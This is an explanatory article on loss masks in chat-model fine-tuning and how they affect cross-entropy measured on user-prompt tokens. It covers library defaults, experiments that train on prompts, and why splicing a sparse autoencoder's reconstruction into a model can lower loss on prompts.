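# Measuring loss on prompt tokens that a chat model was not trained to predict

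## Chat models, loss masks and the scoring problem

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for each possible next token. Tokens are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and a few special markers. Developers make a chat model in several steps, two of which matter here. They first train a network to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune the base model on example conversations so that it answers messages.

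In the second step, developers usually train the model to predict only the assistant's words. The system prompt, the user's messages and any tool output stay in the model's context, but the training loss doesn't include the model's predictions of them. Researchers still measure how well models predict this text, to test interpretability tools, compare models, or find out how well a model anticipates what its users write. A score on this text can mean something quite different from the same score on the assistant's text.

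### Next-token prediction and its score

After each token the model outputs a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. Cross-entropy grades that output against the token that actually came next. The general definition sums over the whole vocabulary, but, as lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) point out, the correct distribution puts 1 on the actual next word and 0 on all the others, so a single term survives:

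$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{actual next token})$$

Suppose the text is "Lima is in Peru", with one token per word, and after "Lima" a model gives "is" a probability of 1/4, "in" 1/8 and "Peru" 1/2, each predicted from the words before it. The three losses are 1.386, 2.079 and 0.693 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Their average, 1.386, is the cross-entropy of the passage. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here exactly 4, which means the average loss is the same as if the model had given four tokens equal probability at each step.

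The score depends only on the probability the model assigns to the actual token at each position. The model could redistribute the remaining probability among the tens of thousands of other tokens without changing the score. A high loss doesn't by itself mean the model is faulty, since some text is hard to predict, such as the first word of a stranger's question.

### From base model to chat model

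The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter illustrates the effect of fine-tuning with a question about the capital of France. A base model may well continue with more questions about capitals, because lists of questions are a common kind of text. After fine-tuning, the model replies that the capital is Paris. Developers wrap each message in a chat template so that the network can distinguish the roles in a conversation. The template is a fixed set of markers that divide the text into system, user, assistant and tool turns, but the network still receives one flat sequence of tokens.

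The loss function stays the same as in pretraining. What changes is the set of tokens it covers. A loss mask assigns each token $x_t$ a number $m_t$, which is 1 if the token counts as a target and 0 if it does not, and training minimises

$$L = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before token $t$. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) treats zero loss on the prompt as the conventional objective. For models that call tools, *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) extends the zeros to whatever the tools return. Recipes differ in the details, for instance in whether earlier assistant turns count: the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one variant of the Mellum 2 model that trains on all of them and another that trains only on the last.

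The short conversation below illustrates the loss mask. Its template follows the one used for the Tülu models in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023). One marker opens each user turn, another opens each assistant turn, and a third closes each answer. The user asks for the capital of Peru and then for the capital of Chile. For simplicity, every word is one token, and both answers count toward the loss.

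| Position | Token | Mask | Next token, which this position predicts | Does that prediction carry loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker opening a user turn | 0 | Capital | no |
| 2 | Capital | 0 | of | no |
| 3 | of | 0 | Peru | no |
| 4 | Peru | 0 | ? | no |
| 5 | ? | 0 | marker opening an assistant turn | no |
| 6 | marker opening an assistant turn | 0 | Lima | yes |
| 7 | Lima | 1 | marker closing an answer | yes |
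| 8 | marker closing an answer | 1 | marker opening a user turn | no |
| 9 | marker opening a user turn | 0 | And | no |
| 10 | And | 0 | Chile | no |
| 11 | Chile | 0 | ? | no |
| 12 | ? | 0 | marker opening an assistant turn | no |
| 13 | marker opening an assistant turn | 0 | Santiago | yes |
| 14 | Santiago | 1 | marker closing an answer | yes |
| 15 | marker closing an answer | 1 | (nothing follows) | – |

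The third and fifth columns differ because the mask at each position applies to the token there as a target, while the model's output at position $i$ predicts token $i+1$. Position 6 holds a template marker with a mask of 0, but its output carries loss because it predicts "Lima". The token at position 8 is a target, which is how the model learns to stop, but the output there, which predicts that a new user turn will open, is not scored. Four of the fourteen predictions in the table carry loss.

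Training code handles this by shifting one list against the other. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation describes a one-token shift between inputs and labels, with the label −100 at positions that the loss should skip. *ECHO-2* (2026), a framework for reinforcement learning, also aligns its masks with the shifted targets. Anyone who measures loss afterwards has to make the same adjustment. Without it, averaging over every position in the user's turn and its surrounding markers mixes the prediction of "Lima" with predictions that the fine-tuning loss excluded.

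A mask of 0 removes a prediction from the loss, but the network still uses the token in its computation. To produce "Santiago" at position 13, the network has to draw on what it computed at position 11, where the user named Chile, and fine-tuning can adjust that earlier computation when that improves the answer. Fine-tuning does not directly correct the network's prediction at position 11 that a question mark comes next.

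### Activations, autoencoders and splicing

Much of the measurement at prompt positions comes from interpretability research, which studies a network's internal activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each position and layer. This research often focuses on the residual stream, a running total at each position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this description. Earlier layers pass information to later ones through the residual stream, so an error in it reaches all the layers after it.

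A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to break such a vector into parts that a person can interpret. It is a small separate network with an encoder and a decoder. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a large public collection of SAEs, write it as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $f(x)$ is a much longer list of feature strengths, $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of them to zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training rewards a small squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and penalises activating many features at once. For *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 features each. Roughly a hundred features in each SAE were active on an average token of ordinary text.

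The reconstruction is never perfect, and there are two ways to ask how much the error matters. The direct one compares vectors. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the SAE's squared error by the error of a trivial rival that always outputs the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

FVU measures how closely the SAE copies the activation, where 0 is a perfect copy and 1 is no better than using the mean. It does not measure whether the network needs the part the SAE failed to copy.

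The other way is splicing. The researcher runs the network up to the chosen layer, swaps the activation for its reconstruction, and lets the rest of the forward pass continue. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out the usual procedure as three runs over the same text: one clean, one with the activation set to zero, and one with the reconstruction in its place. Each run has a cross-entropy, and the most direct comparison is delta loss, the price in prediction of using the SAE's version:

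$$\Delta = \text{CE}_{\text{spliced}} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}}$$

Loss recovered puts the same difference on a scale with fixed ends, which is meant to make SAEs at different layers or in different models easier to compare. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{spliced}} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}}}$$

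so that a perfect reconstruction scores 100% and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

Kissane and colleagues measured these losses for the chat model Mistral-7B Instruct on the Pile, a large collection of general text. They excluded extremely large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total. The clean loss was 1.70 nats, the spliced loss 1.78 and the loss with zeros 10.37. Delta loss is therefore 0.08, and loss recovered is $1 - 0.08/8.67$, or about 99%. Although the SAE explained only 69% of the variance in the activations (an FVU of about 0.31), splicing in its output barely worsened the model's predictions.

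Loss recovered changes little even when loss rises substantially, because zeroing a whole layer's residual stream damages the model so badly that the denominator is very large. The team compared two SAEs in the base version of Mistral-7B, one trained on that model and one trained on its chat counterpart. Delta loss rose from 0.12 with the first to 0.28 with the second, while loss recovered fell only from 98.7% to 96.8%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) instead proposes measuring the amount of pretraining compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as the spliced one. Lieberum and colleagues use delta loss as their main measure and FVU as a secondary one.

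Delta loss is typically small. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the standard SAEs for nine open models raise loss by 0.08 to 0.24 nats per prediction. A modest bias at a minority of positions is enough to distort an average that small.

The KL divergence compares the clean model's next-token distribution, $P$, with the spliced model's, $Q$, without using the actual next token. It equals $\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$, where $v$ ranges over the vocabulary, and is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, add it to the training objective of some of their SAEs so that these SAEs learn to preserve the network's predictions as well as its activations.

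### A task that fine-tuning did not set

Delta loss assumes that the clean model's predictions fit the text, so that disturbing them makes them worse. If the next tokens really followed the model's own probabilities, any disturbance would raise the loss on average. Pretraining pushes a base model towards that condition on ordinary text, and fine-tuning pushes a chat model towards it on the assistant's text. Fine-tuning applies no such pressure at masked tokens, where the predictions are left over from pretraining and altered by whatever weight changes helped the model predict the assistant's text. A score at a masked token therefore measures predictions that the chat model was not fine-tuned to make, and Kissane and colleagues call cross-entropy on user prompts "difficult to interpret" for this reason.

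An average can mislead, as these invented numbers for the conversation in the table show. Suppose the clean model gives "And" a probability of 0.02 at position 9 and "Santiago" a probability of 0.90 at position 13. After splicing, the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.60. The loss on "And" falls by 0.69 nats and the loss on "Santiago" rises by 0.41, so the average loss over the two tokens falls by 0.14 nats. By that measure the splice has improved the model, although it has made the correct answer much less likely. Such drops in average loss also occur on real prompts.

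Whether such a loss value is wrong depends on why the researcher measured it, and people score prompt positions for at least three purposes.

Some people want to know how well the model predicts users, perhaps because they are building a simulator of customers or checking whether the model has picked up expectations about the people who write to it. For them, cross-entropy on the user's words is the right measure however the model was trained, and a poor score means the model predicts users poorly. If splicing raises the probability of the user's word "And" from 0.02 to 0.04, the spliced model predicts that word better.

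Others want to know how faithfully a tool reproduces the network. For this purpose the standard is the original model's behaviour, good or bad. If the clean model gives "And" a probability of 0.02, a faithful reconstruction gives it 0.02 as well, and 0.04 is an error even though the loss improves. Cross-entropy brings in a third party, the user, whose choice of words has no bearing on whether the copy is accurate. (Fidelity is also not the whole of an SAE's worth. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests, regard good reconstruction at a given sparsity as necessary but not sufficient.)

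The remaining purpose is to learn how the prompt affects the answer. For this, a researcher would splice at positions 9 to 12 and examine the output from position 13 onwards. Predictions at the prompt positions can be a poor guide to that effect. Suppose the reconstruction at position 11 keeps the fact that the user named a country but loses which one. A question mark is about as likely after "Chile" as after any other country, so the cross-entropy at that position barely changes. The FVU may also be low if the country's identity accounts for little of the variance, even though the model names the wrong capital two positions later.

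## Finding out which tokens carried loss

Anyone who measures loss on prompt tokens first has to find out which tokens were masked when the model was trained, because prompt masking is a convention with many exceptions. One popular fine-tuning library leaves it off by default for ordinary chat data, and some developers deliberately train on prompts because doing so can improve the model's answers. A released chat model has also usually gone through several rounds of training, each with its own mask, so a token that carried no loss in one round may have carried it in another.

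### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

In pretraining, every token is a target. The text includes forum questions, emails, interviews and support requests, so the base model has had plenty of practice predicting the kind of text users write. Some developers also mix chat-formatted conversations into the last part of pretraining. If they keep the pretraining loss there, the model learns to predict user turns, including the chat markers, before anyone applies a mask. This can be hard to detect from outside. Hugging Face notes that some base models, such as Qwen's, come with a chat template. That is a reason to ask what the pretraining data contained, though a template file doesn't prove that the developers trained on it.

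Loss masking usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* cites the Llama and Vicuna reports, among others, as examples of leaving prompts out of the loss. The usual reasoning is that the model will only have to write the assistant's part. The same reasoning applies to tool output, which a search engine or code interpreter will supply when the model is in use.

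Preference tuning often comes next. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method, the model trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the loss depends on how far it favours the better response over the worse one. Forgetting to mask the prompt would make no difference here. With $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ for the better response and $y_2$ for the worse, the prompt's log-probability enters both sides of the comparison and cancels:

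$$[\log p(x) + \log p(y_1 \mid x)] - [\log p(x) + \log p(y_2 \mid x)] = \log p(y_1 \mid x) - \log p(y_2 \mid x)$$

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own rollouts, and a program or a second model scores them. In its simplest form the loss for one rollout is

$$L = -\frac{\sum_t m_t\, A \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

where $A$ measures how much better the rollout scored than expected, and $m_t$ is 1 only for tokens that the model wrote. The mask matters most for agents. Suppose a model writes a search query, receives a page of results and then answers. If the results counted, a correct answer would raise the probability of the search engine's wording and a wrong answer would lower it, although the model chose none of those words. By convention, developers therefore give observation tokens a mask of 0, though some experiments do train on them.

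A negative $A$ lowers the probability of tokens that did occur. So even at response positions, carrying loss in reinforcement learning is different from training to predict a given text. After a lot of reinforcement learning, a model may have high cross-entropy on a good human-written answer.

"Never trained to predict" is too strong a description of the user's words, because a chat model has usually learned to predict similar text, without the chat markers, during pretraining. "Not trained to predict during fine-tuning" is more accurate, though whether it is true depends on the fine-tuning recipe.

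Developers often add template markers to the vocabulary only when they start fine-tuning, and Hugging Face tells anyone who supplies a new template to add its special tokens and enlarge the embedding layer to match. If the marker that opens a user turn first appears at a stage that masks it, the model may never have been trained to predict it. Many templates, however, close every turn with the same token, which then carries loss after the model's answers but not after the user's messages.

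### Library settings

When developers publish their training code, readers can check the library, its settings and the format of the data, all of which affect the loss mask. Version 1.12 of TRL, Hugging Face's fine-tuning library, puts loss only on the completion if each example consists of a prompt and a completion. If each example is a whole conversation, stored as a list of messages, it puts loss on the full sequence, including user messages, unless the developer sets `assistant_only_loss=True`. The documentation's example of turning a base model into a chat model uses a multi-turn dataset and leaves that option off.

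A reply in the forum thread *Automatic -100 masking of the questions in Labels* explains that the usual data-preparation code copies the input tokens into the list of labels, then writes −100 over only the padding, the filler that brings short examples up to a common length. The questions therefore keep their labels and carry loss.

Other libraries mask prompts by default. LlamaFactory's *Arguments* page lists false as the default for both `train_on_prompt` and `mask_history`, so the user's text carries no loss but every earlier assistant turn does. Levanter's *Dataset Format Reference* lists true as the default for `mask_user_turns`. Axolotl uses `train_on_inputs`, which *Template-free axolotl*, a practitioner's guide, sets to false to mask chosen segments of the data.

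| Library and data format | User's text | Earlier assistant turns |
|---|---|---|
| TRL, whole conversations | carries loss | carry loss |
| TRL, whole conversations, `assistant_only_loss=True` | masked | carry loss |
| TRL, prompt and completion | masked | masked if they are part of the prompt |
| LlamaFactory | masked | carry loss |
| LlamaFactory, `mask_history=True` | masked | masked |
| Levanter | masked | carry loss |

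How training treated earlier assistant turns matters to anyone who uses "assistant text" as the trained baseline. Under some of these settings, only the last answer in a conversation carried loss, so the earlier answers belong with the masked tokens even though they look the same as the last one.

End-of-turn tokens need a separate check because training setups treat them differently. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* page describes a training template for the LFM2 models that leaves the assistant's opening marker out of the loss, because the model doesn't write it, and includes the answer, the closing marker and the line break after it. Levanter's sample template includes the closing marker but not the line break. Axolotl can train on all end-of-text tokens, on the one at the end of each trained turn (the default), or only on the last one in the conversation.

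Training code can also mask the wrong tokens. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* warns that a model may fail to learn when to stop if the padding token and the end-of-text token are the same. Code that masks the padding then also masks the end-of-text tokens that mark real endings.

Truncation can change which tokens carry loss even when the masking setting is correct. TRL keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each example by default, and LlamaFactory cuts examples off at 2,048. The final answer in a long conversation may be cut off and carry no loss, and an example with a very long prompt may have no targets left.

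Fine-tuning can also change the template. To train only on assistant text, TRL must locate where that text begins and ends, so it replaces the templates of well-known model families with patched versions. Its Qwen3 version keeps the model's reasoning in every assistant turn, including those where the original template drops it. An evaluator who formats conversations with the original template may therefore score tokens in contexts that did not occur during fine-tuning.

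The reliable test is to build one real training batch, select the tokens whose label isn't −100, and turn them back into text. If that text includes a user's question, the model was trained to predict it. A reply in the thread *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True* recommends this check because a run can finish without errors while the wrong tokens receive loss. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book organised around failed runs, has a chapter called "The Masking Bug That Silently Kills SFT" (supervised fine-tuning).

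### Training on prompts deliberately

In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested Instruction Modelling, a method that puts loss on the instruction as well as the answer but leaves out the template's markers, which they regard as static text. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on seven datasets, once with the usual mask and once with their own, and scored the resulting models on 18 standard language tasks and three tests of open-ended writing. One of the writing tests, AlpacaEval 1.0, measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

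| Training data | Examples | Mean of 18 tasks: masked → prompt loss | AlpacaEval 1.0 win rate (%): masked → prompt loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,030 | 48.79 → 49.60 | 33.06 → 32.94 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 3k | 2,996 | 46.58 → 48.95 | 13.42 → 15.11 |
| Alpagasus Alpaca 5k | 5,305 | 45.29 → 47.47 | 16.29 → 19.52 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 45.54 → 48.00 | 21.54 → 30.77 |
| Less Tydiqa | 13,533 | 48.21 → 48.70 | 5.12 → 10.10 |
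| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 47.18 → 47.84 | 4.42 → 9.78 |
| Less BBH ICL | 13,533 | 48.28 → 49.15 | 36.20 → 44.15 |

The mean task score rose on all seven datasets, but only one of the fourteen tuned models beat the base model's 49.32. On these tasks, prompt loss mostly reduced the damage from fine-tuning. The win rates that doubled started from about 5%. On MT-Bench, another of the writing tests, scores fell for two of the seven datasets.

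Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to reduced overfitting, and their loss measurements support this. When loss was measured only on answers, the model trained with prompt loss had higher loss than the model trained without it on their LIMA training data (1.45 nats against 1.37), but lower loss on a sample of Tülu 2 data that neither had trained on (1.17 against 1.32). Its answers to the training prompts also overlapped less with the reference answers. A KL penalty, which keeps the tuned model close to the base model, was not an adequate replacement for prompt loss. On the larger Dolly set, it brought the task average back up to 49.31, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a harder version of the test, fell from 2.28% to 0.04% because the penalty had almost prevented the model from learning to follow instructions.

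*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* proposes a more general method, Weighted Instruction Tuning, which replaces the zeros and ones with two adjustable weights:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\left[\lambda_p \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{prompt}} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \lambda_r \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{response}} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens with nonzero weight. Setting $(\lambda_p, \lambda_r)$ to (0, 1) gives the usual masked loss, and (1, 1) gives the pretraining loss. Each weight was set to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 in every combination except (0, 0), which trains nothing, for a total of 35 settings. Repeating these with five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets produced 525 fine-tuned models, each scored on five benchmarks.

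The best setting beat the usual mask by 6.55% on average across the 15 combinations of model and dataset, but the median gain was between 2% and 3%. Six combinations gained more than 10%, with a maximum of about 20% for Mistral-7B on a cleaned version of the Alpaca dataset. The other nine gained less than 5%.

The comparison also favours the new method, because it is between the best of 35 runs and a single run, and the best run was chosen on the same benchmarks that are reported. Some gain would appear even if the weights had no effect. A second experiment, which added a round of DPO, gives an idea of how much the choice of weights matters. The weights that were best after DPO for each combination gave an average gain of 8.01%, but those that had looked best before DPO gave only 2.44%.

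The paper stresses that the usual mask did not have the best average score in any of the 15 combinations. This is weak evidence against it, because there were 35 settings. If all 35 were equally good and the best score in each combination were a matter of chance, any given setting would have about a 65% probability of never scoring best.

When each benchmark is taken separately, the best prompt weight was zero in 32 of 75 cases. If the best results had been spread evenly over the 35 settings, that number would have been about 11. Counted this way, the experiment supports masking the prompt more often than its headline result suggests, though a nonzero prompt weight could still bring large gains in particular cases.

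With $\lambda_r = 0$, the model trains to predict only the prompt tokens. On the large and varied Tülu 2 data, models trained this way still outperformed the base models on every benchmark except AlpacaEval.

Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages*, tried prompt loss because the prompts themselves might help a model learn African languages, which make up very little of most pretraining data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30,000 synthetic school mathematics problems in nine languages, with and without a mask on the prompts, and tested both versions on 250 questions in each of five African languages, English and French.

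Average accuracy was 39.4% without the mask and 38.7% with it, or 31.8% and 29.7% for the African languages alone. The overall gap is 12 correct answers out of 1,750, with one training run of each kind. The masked model did better in Igbo, Hausa, English and French, four of the seven languages. Yoruba accounts for the unmasked model's overall lead, at 25.6% against 19.6%, and if it is excluded the masked model is slightly ahead. Ogundepo and colleagues describe the advantage as slight, and it could easily be noise, but they kept the prompt loss in their later experiments. Their best model, which averaged 57.7%, was therefore trained directly on user-side text, and a reader who assumed that the prompt was masked, as is usual, would misjudge any loss measured on that text.

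### When prompt loss helps

Shi and colleagues found the largest gains where instructions were long and answers short. Their method helped more on a dataset of scientific literature, where instructions were 24.7 times as long as answers, than on Tülu 2, where instructions were about half as long as answers. When they drew samples of different sizes from Tülu 2 and kept the ratio of instruction length to answer length at about 10, the gain was larger with fewer examples. They also cite work by Huerta-Enochian, who found that the weight on the prompt mattered for data with short completions but not for data with long ones.

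Part of the benefit of training on prompts may come from weaker training on the answers, regardless of what the model learns from the prompts. Suppose a prompt has 300 tokens and its answer 30, and the training code averages the loss over all targets. With the prompt masked, each answer token contributes 1/30 of the loss. If prompt and answer tokens are weighted equally, each answer token contributes 1/330, and the prompt supplies ten elevenths of the total. Training then pushes the model much less towards memorising a small set of short answers. If the prompt has 50 tokens and the answer 100, each answer token's share only falls from 1/100 to 1/150, and training changes far less.

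*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* reports a trend opposite to Shi and colleagues' finding on length: the best prompt weight tended to be higher where responses were long relative to prompts. But the correlation was 0.5 across only three datasets. Half of the possible rankings of three items would give a correlation at least that high, so the result is very weak evidence against their finding.

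The best prompt weight depends more clearly on the benchmark. It averaged 0.48 on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, and 0.17 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. Two teams could therefore train identical models and disagree about the best weight because they used different benchmarks.

"Loss on the prompt" means slightly different things in each experiment. Weighted Instruction Tuning divides the loss by the number of tokens with a nonzero weight, so including the prompt reduces the answer's contribution. Ogundepo and colleagues sum the loss over all training tokens, so including the prompt leaves the answer's term unchanged. They also started from a chat-trained model, whereas the other two teams started from base models. Prompt loss is worth trying on data with long prompts, short answers and few examples. The evidence gives little reason to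 expect a large gain on other data. An evaluator can't infer from good benchmark scores which loss a developer used.

### When the recipe is unpublished

A model report may state which tokens carried loss, as the *Mellum2 Technical Report* does for earlier assistant turns. If it only names a library, the evaluator also needs the version, the data format and any changed settings. In TRL, the format alone can determine whether prompt tokens carry loss. A template with tags around the assistant's text suggests that someone prepared it for assistant-only loss, but not that they turned the option on.

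Without training code, an evaluator has to rely on the model's predictions. If the base model is available, the evaluator can compare how well the base and chat models predict user messages. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* made this comparison on training prompts from Tülu 2. Ordinary masked tuning lowered the probability of the prompts, while the best weighted settings raised it for the Llama and Gemma models. For Mistral, the best setting gave the prompt no weight, and the shift was negligible. A chat model that predicts user messages much better than its base model was therefore probably trained to predict some of them. The lack of such an improvement is weaker evidence that user messages were masked, because later training could hide the effect of a small prompt weight. The comparison also can't show whether the base model had already been trained on unmasked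 conversations.

Text that is the same across conversations allows a sharper test. When a conversation has no system prompt, Qwen2's template, which Hugging Face's page reproduces, inserts a sentence telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. If that sentence had carried loss in thousands of examples, the model should predict it almost perfectly from the first word. Longer, more unusual boilerplate would make a better test, because this sentence is common on the web. The evaluator could also test the marker that opens a new user turn, since in multi-turn data it follows nearly every finished answer except the last. The evaluator should score the first occurrence in each conversation, because models readily copy patterns from earlier in their context.

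Models whose masks are known can help an evaluator interpret the measurements. The evaluator can fine-tune two copies of a small base model on the same public conversations, one with the prompts masked and one without, and see which copy the model under study resembles. This comparison can reveal heavy training on prompts, but it can't reliably distinguish a prompt weight of 0.1 from zero or identify the training stage at which the loss applied. It isn't possible for a commercial model whose interface doesn't return probabilities for input tokens.

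If the loss mask remains uncertain, the evaluator should report it as unknown and give separate scores for the user's words, template markers, tool output, earlier assistant turns and the final answer. If the developers later publish the training recipe, readers can then tell which scores cover tokens the model was trained to predict, which they couldn't do with a single average over the conversation.

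## Where cross-entropy misleads on user prompts

Splicing an SAE's reconstruction into a language model normally raises the loss. In 2024, two teams measured chat models' loss on user prompts and found that it sometimes fell instead. An SAE computes its reconstruction from the activation alone, so the reconstruction can't contain any information about the prompt that the activation lacked. If the loss still falls, the unmodified model was using the information in the activation poorly, at least for predicting the user's next word.

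### Two measurements from 2024

Kissane and colleagues had Mistral-7B Instruct answer about 50 instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, using greedy sampling, which always picks the most probable next token. In one test they spliced only at the user's prompt tokens and measured the loss on those tokens, and in a second test they did the same for the rollout. They repeated both tests on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat and the chat version of the first Gemma 2B. For each chat model they tried two SAEs, one trained on its own activations and one on those of its base model. All of the SAEs were trained on the Pile without a chat template, and the team again left out extremely large activations.

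| Chat model | SAE trained on | Loss on prompts: clean → spliced | Loss on rollouts: clean → spliced | Variance explained on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | chat model | 3.25 → 3.17 | 0.16 → 0.46 | 62.6% |
| Mistral-7B | base model | 3.25 → 3.25 | 0.16 → 0.49 | 52.3% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | chat model | 4.20 → 6.55 | 0.62 → 1.20 | 67.1% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | base model | 4.20 → 3.69 | 0.62 → 1.31 | 55.3% |
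| Gemma 2B | chat model | 6.43 → 6.40 | 0.32 → 0.72 | 74.4% |
| Gemma 2B | base model | 6.43 → 46.40 | 0.32 → 19.45 | far below zero |

All six SAEs raised the loss on rollouts. On prompts, three of the six lowered it, one in each model. (Gemma's base-model SAE failed on everything, because chat tuning had changed that model's weights unusually much.)

The largest drop came from Qwen's base-model SAE. With the activation set to zero, Qwen's loss on the prompts was 15.06, so

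$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{3.69 - 4.20}{15.06 - 4.20} = 1 + \frac{0.51}{10.86} \approx 1.047$$

or about 105%, on a scale where 100% was supposed to mean a perfect copy. Qwen's other SAE, trained on the chat model itself, explained more of the variance in the activations but recovered only 78% of the loss. Anyone choosing between the two by loss recovered would pick the one that copied the activations less accurately. That doesn't make the chat-model SAE the better choice, since an increase of 2.35 nats means it disturbed the predictions badly. But the base-model SAE disturbed them too, in a direction that happened to suit what the users wrote.

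The sample was only fifty short instructions, probably about a thousand tokens, and the tables give no error margins. The drops of 0.08 in Mistral and 0.03 in Gemma could be chance, but Qwen's drop of 0.51 is much harder to explain that way.

Lieberum and colleagues then saw the same effect in a newer and larger model, Gemma 2 9B IT (the instruction-tuned chat version). Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda worked on both projects, so the two teams were not fully independent. Lieberum's team drew random prompts from Google's fine-tuning data for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and generated 1,024 rollouts at temperature 1.0, sampling each token according to the model's own probabilities. On the rollouts, SAEs from the base model raised the loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model. On the user prompts, the team was surprised to find that splicing in a base-model SAE lowered the average loss "in some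 cases".

Their explanation is that, because of the loss mask, post-training doesn't optimize the model to predict the user's prompt well. They state this in one sentence and don't test it.

### Newer models

The closest follow-up work doesn't repeat these experiments. McDougall and colleagues could have, because they trained SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, on real user prompts from two public collections and on the models' own responses. But they evaluate on pretraining text unless they note otherwise, and they report no delta loss for user prompts.

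In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of training SAEs for seven chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and measured delta loss on 5,000 held-out dialogues. Of the 36 percentages in their table, 13 are negative, meaning that the loss fell. Eight of those are within 0.15 of zero, but the largest drops are 2.17% for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.03% for Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues treat a value closer to zero as better, whether it is positive or negative, and don't discuss the sign. They give one figure per SAE for whole dialogues, so a large drop on the user's text could be offsetting a rise on the assistant's, or the drop could have nothing to do with the user's text.

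A more striking set of negative values comes from Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*. An ordinary SAE works at one layer. Theirs chooses a layer separately for each token, by estimating which layer's activation contributes most to the next-token prediction, and puts its reconstruction there. Splicing it in lowered the loss in all four of the chat models they tried:

| Chat model | Delta loss on web text (nats) |
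|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | −1.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.12 |

They mistakenly believed that nobody had reported such an effect for SAEs before. Both 2024 teams had, and so had *Prisma* (2025), a toolkit for studying image models. In *Prisma*, SAE reconstructions at some layers of CLIP and DINO lower the cross-entropy, even though these networks process images and have no user turns to mask. *Prisma* suggests that the SAE may be removing noise.

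The newer results show that the effect isn't limited to models from 2024 and can occur without a chat prompt, so the loss mask alone can't fully explain it. However, none of these results repeats the measurement on user prompts.

### Why the difference can be negative

Take one position in a user's prompt and hold everything before it fixed. Let $q(v)$ be the probability that the user writes token $v$ next, $p(v)$ the clean model's probability for that token, and $p'(v)$ the spliced model's. (The spliced model's distribution was $Q$ in the earlier definition of KL divergence. Here $q$ belongs to the user.) If the user writes $v$, splicing changes the loss by $\log p(v) - \log p'(v)$. The average change over everything the user might write is

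$$\mathbb{E}_q[\Delta] = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{p'(v)}$$

Adding and subtracting $\log q(v)$ inside the sum splits this into two KL divergences:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\Delta] = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p'(v)} - \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p') - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term measures how far the spliced model's predictions are from the user's habits, and the second measures the same distance for the clean model. Delta loss is the first minus the second, so it is negative whenever splicing brings the predictions closer to the user's habits. A test of fidelity needs the distance between the clean model and the spliced one, which the formula does not include.

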